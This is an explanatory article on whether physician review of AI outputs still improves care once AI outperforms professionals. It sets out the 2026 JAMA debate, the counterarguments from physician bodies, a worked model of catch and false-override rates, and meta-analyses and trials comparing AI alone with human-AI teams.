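# Whether humans in the loop still add value once AI outperforms professionals

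## What a human in the loop does, and the argument that it no longer helps

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, change or reject each output of an AI system before it takes effect. Organisations use this arrangement because AI systems make mistakes, and a qualified person who checks every output can stop some of them. That person can also change or reject an output that was right. This risk seemed small while professionals were clearly better than the software, but on a growing number of tasks they no longer are. In 2026, physicians began to argue in public over whether their review still protects patients or has started to harm them.

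*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an ordinary case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer, and nothing happens until the endocrinologist decides whether to accept the flag. Accepting it could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting a reason to forgo the biopsy and reassuring the patient, who comes to harm if the tool was right.

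Suppose instead that the tool books biopsies by itself, while the endocrinologist watches the list of bookings and can cancel any of them. The endocrinologist is now a human on the loop, a person who supervises an autonomous AI system and can step in. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) draws a similar line in its five-level scale of clinical autonomy. At the middle level, software prepares an order, but a clinician must explicitly authorise it for that particular case. One level up, the software carries out a bounded set of actions without authorisation for each case. If nobody changes the output, the result is AI alone, which researchers measure by scoring a model's answers directly.

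The endocrinologist and the tool form a human-AI team, which produces one answer, usually with the person deciding. Suppose the endocrinologist alone classifies 80 of 100 nodules correctly, the endocrinologist with the tool 86, and the tool alone 92. The team does better than the person alone, which is augmentation, but it falls short of complementarity, which requires the team to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital that compares its doctors' results before and after it bought the tool will find a real improvement of six correct answers per hundred. That comparison doesn't show that using the tool's answers unchanged would add another six.

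People in medical computing used to assume, almost without question, that a human and a computer together would outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, identifies this claim as the field's "fundamental theorem" and contrasts it with studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI systems alone outperformed people who had access to those same systems.

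### The argument in JAMA

The sharpest statement of the case against review appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, under the title *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; Neal Khosla, chief executive of the virtual-care company Curai Health; and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. Step by step, their argument runs:

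1. On certain defined cognitive tasks, AI alone already matches or beats licensed physicians.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person gives a worse result than AI alone.
3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving fast while physicians who lean on it may lose skill.
4. So a rule that physicians must review AI's work on those tasks will, as AI improves, come to harm patients.

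They name five tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) give the main comparisons behind the claim that a human in the loop no longer helps.

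| Task | System and measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting information | Google's AMIE, 159 simulated encounters; favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases; correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9% (20 internists, 302 of the cases) |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, 56 difficult cases; correct diagnoses within a budget | About four times the physicians' rate, at 19.1% lower cost per case | Worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet |
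| Treatment | AMIE, simulated encounters; appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
| Chronic disease | Voice-based AI for insulin dosing, randomised trial; median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The margins are large, and stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table, but some of the conditions favoured the software. No physician in practice works without colleagues or reference books. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for AI teammates over AI doctors, points out that AMIE conversed by text, with unlimited time and no responsibility for a real patient. Other conditions worked against the software. Researchers often tested models without prompts or a set-up suited to the clinical task, according to epocrates. Of the five comparisons, only the insulin trial followed patients under treatment.

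The argument depends mostly on the claim that adding a physician makes things worse. Without it, AI's superiority would only be a reason for every physician to use AI. Emanuel and his co-authors support the claim with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments and with chess, where by their account AI alone had overtaken the best human-AI teams by 2017. They attribute the harm to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, which leads people to overrule correct answers. It appeared in roughly three-quarters of the studies on the subject, most strongly among highly trained experts. As an illustration, Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a physician who corrects it becomes more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one.

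However, the claim holds only if AI alone is *consistently* better at the task. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that this condition fails in radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and they favour collaboration there. They also apply the claim to humans "in (or on) the loop", as if the two arrangements carried the same risk, which seems too quick. A supervisor who steps in once in a thousand cases has far fewer chances to overturn a right answer than a reviewer who must rule on all thousand, so evidence about reviewers does not transfer to supervisors without further argument.

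The authors forecast that the gap will widen, and they expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for real cognitive tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated the date in September, in an opinion piece titled *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. The date is for readiness, and Emanuel told Southwick that widespread adoption must wait for regulators, courts and insurers to settle who approves such systems, who is liable for their mistakes and who pays.

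They acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. Most of the evidence comes from simulated exams, and unsettled rules on liability and payment make it hard to test AI alone in live clinics. In a few studies since 2024, physicians still matched or beat AI, for instance on cases with atypical features and on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Models remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests, which are designed to make them fail. Many cognitive tasks are also part of surgery, delivering babies or colonoscopy, which robots cannot yet perform by themselves.

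Two of the JAMA essay's four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad considers this normal for JAMA, where he thinks the vast majority of essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. A financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check how the essay selects its evidence. The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet it relies on results from GPT-4 and o3, which, as epocrates observes, also have successors now. This difference in treatment is easier to defend than it looks, because newer models will probably still win where an older one won, and they may also win where it lost.

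### The case for keeping physicians in charge

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has long preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI's role is to assist. When the AMA adopted its first AI policy in 2018, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that combining AI with a human clinician could improve care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone" (*AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*). This is a claim of complementarity that trials can refute.

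The association's more recent statements have a different emphasis. In August 2026, in the same week as the JAMA article, it released a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that names human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology as the physician's lasting responsibilities. The framework leaves it to physicians to balance competing risks and fit decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. When Axios asked John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, about the article, he did not contest the test scores. He questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine, and doubted that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in an emergency room. According to JUCM's summary, policies from the association's 2026 annual meeting call for physician oversight of AI in patient care and oppose autonomous AI as a substitute for physician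 review in insurance coverage decisions.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), the internists' organisation, recommended in 2024 that AI be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making. Its president, Isaac Opole, also told Medical Xpress (2024) that AI could help with clinician shortages, burnout and administrative work. On 1 October 2026 the ACP and the AMA issued the *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) with the national bodies of family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, and surgeons. Most of organised American medicine therefore now backs the AMA's preferred term, "augmented intelligence".

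Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a case for physicians that depends less on professional authority. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he places AI-aided physicians in the top tier of care and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI with a curated set of facts will often beat physicians at diagnosis and management, and that physicians who intervene may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to extract an accurate picture from a messy real case. But he argues that physicians bring much else to the encounter, and compares them to doormen, whose job includes more than opening the door.

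Emanuel and Baker-Butler, whose reply Wachter published in full, answer that keeping doormen does not cause deaths, whereas physicians make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They also deny that AI needs curated facts, citing a study of 461 real patient visits in which AI questioned the patients itself and then gave better treatment recommendations than physicians who could see them. Their case is strong on diagnosis and treatment, but they assume that physicians' other contributions are worth less than the accuracy lost by keeping them in the loop. Neither side has quantified those contributions.

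Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes widely on medical AI, argues in a post that Southwick quotes that the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. This is a little too strong, since the insulin trial and the 461 visits involved actual patients, but it is true of most of the studies. Topol is not sceptical of AI in general. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) names more accurate reading of medical images as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, based on randomised trials. The JAMA paper also exempts imaging from its argument, so the two sides are close to agreement on the field with the best trials.

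Even a study in a real clinic can measure the wrong thing. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on decades of work on healthcare quality, in which hospitals often improved a measurable process, such as following a guideline, without making patients healthier. It cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI decision-support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it does not refute the prediction about AI alone, but it does show that a better score may not lead to a better outcome.

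### Three questions inside the dispute

Whether the human "helps" can mean three things, and the answers may differ.

One question is whether human review improves the average decision. Almost all the evidence in the JAMA article bears on this question, as did the AMA's 2018 claim. Researchers can settle it for each task by comparing a human working with AI to AI alone on the same cases. The result for one task, such as assessing thyroid nodules, may not hold for another, such as choosing insulin doses.

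Another question is whether review prevents rare disasters, which an average can hide. Over 10,000 prescriptions, a reviewer might replace twenty good choices with slightly worse ones and stop one lethal dose. Accuracy would fall, but most patients would still want the reviewer there. Real reviewers may not stop the lethal dose, however. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on the clinician in the loop as a failsafe. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose work The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises, is doubtful because rushed clinicians lack the time for careful oversight and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Emanuel worries that physicians override too much, and Price that they override too little. Both can be right about the same physician, who may reject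 sound advice in one case and accept a bad dose in another.

The last question is whether patients are owed a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports on an essay by the physicians Parsons and Rodman. They argue that accepting risk and owning the outcome are responsibilities AI cannot assume, however accurate it becomes, so no accuracy trial could refute them. But fairness to the physician also matters. In an interview with Health Populi (2026), Wachter recalled the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop when the AI has been right the last twenty times, goes wrong on the next, and the patient sues the physician.

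The JAMA conclusion about mandatory review depends on more than average results. It holds only if the disasters that reviewers prevent are too few to make up for the errors they add, and if any duty to provide a human decision is either absent or can be met in another way. Neither side has given enough attention to other ways of meeting that duty. The director of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of blood tests a day without repeating any of them, so a duty to answer for a decision does not by itself require a person to sign off every output.

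## How to calculate whether review adds or removes errors

A reviewer removes an error by replacing a wrong AI output with a right one, and adds an error by replacing a right output with a wrong one. Whether review improves the average decision depends on three rates:

- *e*, the AI's error rate, is the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with right ones.
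- *f*, the false override rate, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

Wrong outputs make up a share e of all cases and the reviewer corrects a share c of them, so review removes errors from e·c of all cases. Right outputs make up the other 1 − e and the reviewer spoils a share f of them, so review adds errors to (1 − e)·f of all cases. The net effect on accuracy is the difference:

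e·c − (1 − e)·f

Suppose an endocrinologist reviews an AI tool's readings of 10,000 thyroid nodules, correcting 40% of the wrong readings and wrongly changing 5% of the right ones. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, the endocrinologist corrects 800 of its 2,000 errors and wrongly changes 400 of its 8,000 right readings, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If a better tool is wrong only 5% of the time, the same endocrinologist corrects 200 errors and wrongly changes 475 right readings, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%.

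Review breaks even when e·c equals (1 − e)·f. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate, below which review adds more errors than it removes:

e = f / (c + f)

In this example, the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.45, or 11.1%. The endocrinologist is eight times as likely to override a wrong reading as a right one, so review stops helping once right readings outnumber wrong ones by more than eight to one.

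| AI error rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 | Right readings spoiled, f = 5% | Change in accuracy | Right readings spoiled, f = 0.1% | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 400 | +4.0 points | 8 | +7.9 points |
| 11.1% | 444 | 444 | 0 | 9 | +4.4 points |
| 5% | 200 | 475 | −2.75 points | 9.5 | +1.9 points |
| 1% | 40 | 495 | −4.55 points | 10 | +0.3 points |

If the endocrinologist wrongly changes 0.1% of the AI's correct readings (f = 0.1%), the break-even error rate drops to about 0.25%, so review still helps when the AI is wrong in 1% of readings. Better AI therefore makes review harmful only if f does not fall too, though f has to fall a long way. For review to break even at an AI error rate of 1%, an endocrinologist who still catches 40% of errors can wrongly change no more than 0.4% of correct readings.

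In the example with f at 5%, the human-AI team improves from 84% to 94.45% as the tool gets better. Review does harm only in comparison with AI alone, which improves faster. The JAMA essay's warning that people in the loop will worsen care as AI improves should be read in that relative sense.

### What the rates look like in practice

A high catch rate does not show that review works. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. The number of overrides does not show it either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who override it a third of the time. The team's accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong answers and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

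A reviewer who detects an error must also find the right answer to correct it. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected a wrong AI suggestion then answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. Some planning models leave out reviewer mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which calculates how many cases to send to people within a fixed budget, assumes that the reviewer identifies negative cases perfectly. A reviewer who never changes a right answer to a wrong one can't lower accuracy, so such a model cannot show the harm that Emanuel and his co-authors describe.

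*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the same condition in different notation: when people overrule the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right. The paper also includes counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Readers can calculate each rate from those counts.

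| Task | AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even error rate | Final answer against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 22.2% | 85.9% | 11.2% | 11.5% | +10.4 points |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 27.1% | 41.8% | 5.5% | 11.6% | +7.3 points |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 20.0% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 14.2% | +4.3 points |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 19.2% | 39.4% | 9.9% | 20.1% | −0.5 points |
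| Knee lesions on MRI | 19.8% | 66.3% | 20.0% | 23.2% | −3.0 points |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 30.0% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 37.8% | −3.6 points |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 16.5% | 48.6% | 16.3% | 25.2% | −5.6 points |

The colorectal endoscopists' rates were very close to the example's 40% and 5%. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four losses to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That explanation does not fit the knee study well, because the radiologists there corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, a higher share than the colorectal endoscopists did. They lost accuracy because they also changed a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. Most of the studies used a simulated AI, and the AI in every study was wrong at least 16% of the time, so the table provides little evidence about f when AI errors are rare.

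### Severity, time and delay

The formula so far counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the tool's errors are mostly missed cancers, the endocrinologist's false overrides mostly cause unnecessary biopsies, and a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. If k is this ratio, the net benefit of review is k·e·c − (1 − e)·f.

At an error rate of 1%, the endocrinologist corrects 40 errors in 10,000 readings, which together are as harmful as 800 unnecessary biopsies, and causes 495 unnecessary biopsies. Review therefore prevents harm equal to 305 biopsies, although accuracy still falls by 4.55 points. Weighting errors by harm lowers the break-even error rate from 11.1% to 0.62%. At an error rate of 1%, review reduces harm if the errors it corrects are more than about 12.4 times as harmful as those it introduces, as long as the endocrinologist catches dangerous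 errors as often as trivial ones. If dangerous errors are harder to see, an average catch rate of 40% overstates the benefit. The errors a reviewer introduces can also be more harmful than those they correct, for example when they cancel a treatment that the patient needed.

The rarer errors are, the more harmful a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify a more suspicious reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI systems as overseers of another AI's work. Showing them a detailed record of how that AI had proceeded cut the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised false alarms on sound work from 39% to 60%. With equal amounts of flawed and sound work, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one item in a hundred were flawed, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as harmful, assuming the same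 rates.

Reviewing 10,000 nodules at five minutes each also takes 833 hours of a specialist's time. If the reviews prevent harm equal to 305 unnecessary biopsies, they are worthwhile only if sparing one patient a biopsy justifies more than 2.7 hours of specialist work, and only if the specialist has no better use for the time. Waiting for review also harms patients, including the 9,900 whose readings were right. If the delay does each patient one-hundredth of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, the net benefit falls from 305 biopsies to 205. At three-hundredths, it falls to 5.

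*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) turns these costs into a rule for each field that software reads from a document. Suppose reviewers leave 2% of fields wrong, and a review costs 1% of the loss from an error. Review is then worthwhile only for fields where the software's chance of being correct is below 97%. Fields where an error costs more need a higher cut-off, so using one cut-off for a whole document is usually a mistake.

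Even a reviewer who never turns a right answer into a wrong one should sometimes stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a case in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it leads to ten hours of lost time. Checking takes more time than it saves once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. Someone has to audit 352 outputs and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

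### An AI that is right 99.9% of the time

Emanuel told Southwick that physicians who correct an AI with 99.9% accuracy are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. The same calculation supports him at the example's rates. Such an AI makes 100 errors in 100,000 readings, and the endocrinologist corrects 40 of them but makes 4,995 correct readings wrong. If f, the rate of false overrides, is only 0.1%, the endocrinologist still makes about 100 correct readings wrong. Review removes more errors than it adds only if f is below about 0.04%, or one false override in every 2,500 correct readings. Even perfect review could add only 0.1 points of accuracy.

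The remark is therefore correct for any reviewer who resembles the clinicians in the seven studies, but it assumes, among other things, that all errors do equal harm. At a severity ratio of 20, a reviewer with an f of 0.1% does far more good than harm, but one with an f of 5% would need a ratio of about 125.

Emanuel also assumes that the physician reviews every case. If the AI can flag its doubtful answers, people can review only those, and the calculation then depends on the AI's error rate on those cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence items that went to people, or 62%. An AI that makes very few errors overall could still have a high error rate on its low-confidence answers, if its confidence tracks its accuracy.

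The most important assumption is that f stays high as the AI improves. Emanuel told Southwick that physicians' corrections become more error-prone "the better and better AI is". That follows if f falls more slowly than the AI's error rate, and whether it does is an empirical question about reviewers.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewer detects. This is probably the only practical way to measure c when real errors are this rare, but it also makes errors more common and may keep the reviewer unusually alert. Measuring f requires outputs that someone has already confirmed are correct. By the same arithmetic as in Lijo's audits, showing that f is below 0.04% would take about 7,500 such outputs with no false overrides. Few organisations are likely to have done this.

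### Why the catch rate and the false override rate change

An ideal reviewer would never reduce accuracy. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, explains why. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) bases the best threshold for acting on how common the signal is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. For a reviewer, the signal is an AI error. When the tool is wrong 20% of the time, right readings outnumber wrong ones four to one, so an override is justified once the evidence is more than four times as likely to appear with a wrong reading as with a right one. At an error rate of 1%, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that the best threshold depends on the system's output, so the endocrinologist should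 need less evidence to order a biopsy when the tool has flagged the nodule.

A reviewer who followed this rule would override less as the AI improved, so c and f would both fall. Effort should also fall. In Lijo's model, a worker who minimises total time catches 92% of errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 58% at an error rate of 2% and 15% at 1%. A low catch rate may therefore be a sensible response to a good AI, but it may also occur because reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare.

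The evidence on whether people adjust enough is mixed. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that people switched to the AI's answer more often when they expected it to be more accurate. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people a fraud-detection task and told them that their decision aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable systematically followed it. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation based on data about human reliance, the probability of accepting the AI's advice rises by only about 0.08 as the AI's accuracy goes from 50% to 90%. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists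 said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression.

Most of this evidence supports Emanuel's assumption that f falls too slowly. But the AI systems studied were mostly far less accurate than 99.9%, and distrusting a mediocre tool is reasonable. Starke and Baber's result suggests that f might drop sharply once people regard a system as practically infallible.

Reviewers' skill matters too, but the most skilled reviewers may not be the ones who trust the AI most. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that was right on 95.0% of 100 images. With its help, junior residents reached 86.6%, senior residents 93.8% and professors 89.7%, all below the AI alone. The professors were by far the most accurate without AI, but when they disagreed with it they accepted its answer only 66% of the time,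 compared with 84% for the senior residents. The professors finished 5.3 points below the AI, so they must have changed at least 5.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Across all the groups, clinicians rejected an AI answer that contradicted their first diagnosis in 104 cases, and they were right in only 33 of them. They spent a median of three seconds on each image, so more careful reviewers might do better.

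If the endocrinologist in the example trusts the AI more and overrides it half as often, whether it is right or wrong, c falls to 20% and f to 2.5%. This halves the loss at an error rate of 5%, but review still adds more errors than it removes. The break-even error rate stays at 11.1% because the endocrinologist is no better at telling wrong readings from right ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar result for 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications, with explanations. Showing the extra information cut f from 32% to 23%, but it also cut c from 44% to 35%. The human-AI teams were still less accurate than the AI alone, though the gap shrank from 13 percentage points to 8. The break-even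 error rate fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%.

A different display did better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people checked facts the AI was unsure about. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on items the AI had right, so f fell. Their accuracy on items the AI had wrong, and therefore c, did not change significantly.

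### Overriding, flagging and second looks

The reviewer's powers also change f. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists stopping, overriding and modifying among the ways a human overseer can intervene. If a reviewer can override freely, every mistaken objection produces a wrong output, but if the reviewer can only flag, delay or request a second look, the same objection changes the output only when whoever resolves the flag agrees.

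Suppose the endocrinologist must get a second endocrinologist to agree before changing a reading. If the two have the same rates and make their mistakes independently, both will object to 16% of wrong readings (40% of 40%) and 0.25% of right ones (5% of 5%). If a definitive test settles every flag instead, f is zero and c stays at 40%.

| What the reviewer may do | c | f | Break-even error rate | Change at e = 5% | Change at e = 1% |
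|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override freely | 40% | 5% | 11.1% | −2.75 points | −4.55 points |
| Override only if a second reviewer agrees | 16% | 0.25% | 1.5% | +0.56 points | −0.09 points |
| Flag for a definitive test | 40% | 0% | 0% | +2.0 points | +0.4 points |

Flagging looks by far the best option here, but at an error rate of 1%, the endocrinologist flags 535 nodules to correct 40 errors, or about 13 tests per correction. If the definitive test is itself a biopsy, flagging fails to prevent most of the harm it was meant to avoid.

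The row for two reviewers is also optimistic, because people often find the same cases hard, so their mistakes overlap. Real data still point in the same direction. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, in which the AI was right 77% of the time on average. It compared two procedures. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke any tie. The tie-break procedure was right 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, the tie-break procedure was more accurate overall in all ten datasets. However, it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, it narrowed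 the gap but did not necessarily close it.

Requiring a larger majority makes overrides more reliable still. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. Few hospitals could spare seven radiologists for each scan, but a hospital might convene a panel for the few cases a first reviewer flags.

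None of these arrangements helps when waiting is dangerous. If an AI correctly recommends immediate treatment for a stroke, a reviewer who holds the order for a second opinion may do as much harm as one who cancels it. In that case, f should include the delay.

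## Studies comparing AI alone with professionals who use AI

The claim that a person makes a stronger AI's results worse rests mainly on one paper, the meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the paper analyzed 370 effect sizes, each a single number summarizing one comparison.

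That number is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average), with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the human-AI teams averaged 2.3 points less than whatever they were compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Researchers can use Hedges' g to average the results of a study of X-rays with those of a study of hotel reviews, but they can't tell from it how many more patients at a hospital would get the wrong diagnosis.

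| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

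On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The overall loss of 0.23 combines two opposite results. Teams beat both the person and the AI when the person was stronger, but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, with a loss of 0.54. The argument in JAMA concerns only tasks where AI is ahead, so the second result is the relevant one.

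Vaccaro and colleagues compare experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. The difference between the teams' results must therefore come from how often people corrected the AI's errors and how often they overrode its right answers. The team beat the AI by 17 points on birds, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. The team did 4 points worse than the AI on reviews, so people must have overridden at least 5.5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis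 would explain why human review stops helping at about the point where AI overtakes the reviewer.

Human-AI teams fare better on creation tasks, where participants produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, than on decision tasks, where they choose from a fixed set of options. However, the average gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, so the difference is weaker evidence than people often assume. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job from the start. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

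### Does the result hold for newer AI?

Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were simple classifiers that predate today's language models. The results also varied greatly from one experiment to the next. The loss may have been fading, since *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, reports that it disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

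In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update limited to generative AI that draws on 420 papers, few of them in the earlier set. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks this loss to 0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the team checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step, so some entries are probably wrong. I² (the share of the variation that chance in sampling cannot explain) was still above 90%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

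Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured AI alone, so most of the published research can show augmentation but not complementarity.

Using "the better of the two" as the baseline gives it a slight advantage, because luck will have helped whichever had the higher measured average. An organisation also has to know in advance which partner is better to act on the result. Neither point matters much for the tasks in the JAMA article, where the AI's lead is large.

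### Physicians with a language model

Medicine has the most detailed trials with an AI-alone arm. The best known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4 in late 2023. It gave 50 physicians in general specialties, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half the physicians could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their normal reference tools, and the other half had only the reference tools. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have memorised them.

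For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each part without knowing where the answer came from. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 alone three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%. Its estimated lead over physicians without AI was 16 points, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30.

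This trial did a lot to spread the idea that physicians waste good advice, but people have read more into it than it can support. The data are compatible with GPT-4 having helped physicians by as much as 8 points or hurt them by as much as 4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that nobody tested the usual explanations for the gap, which include poor prompts and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

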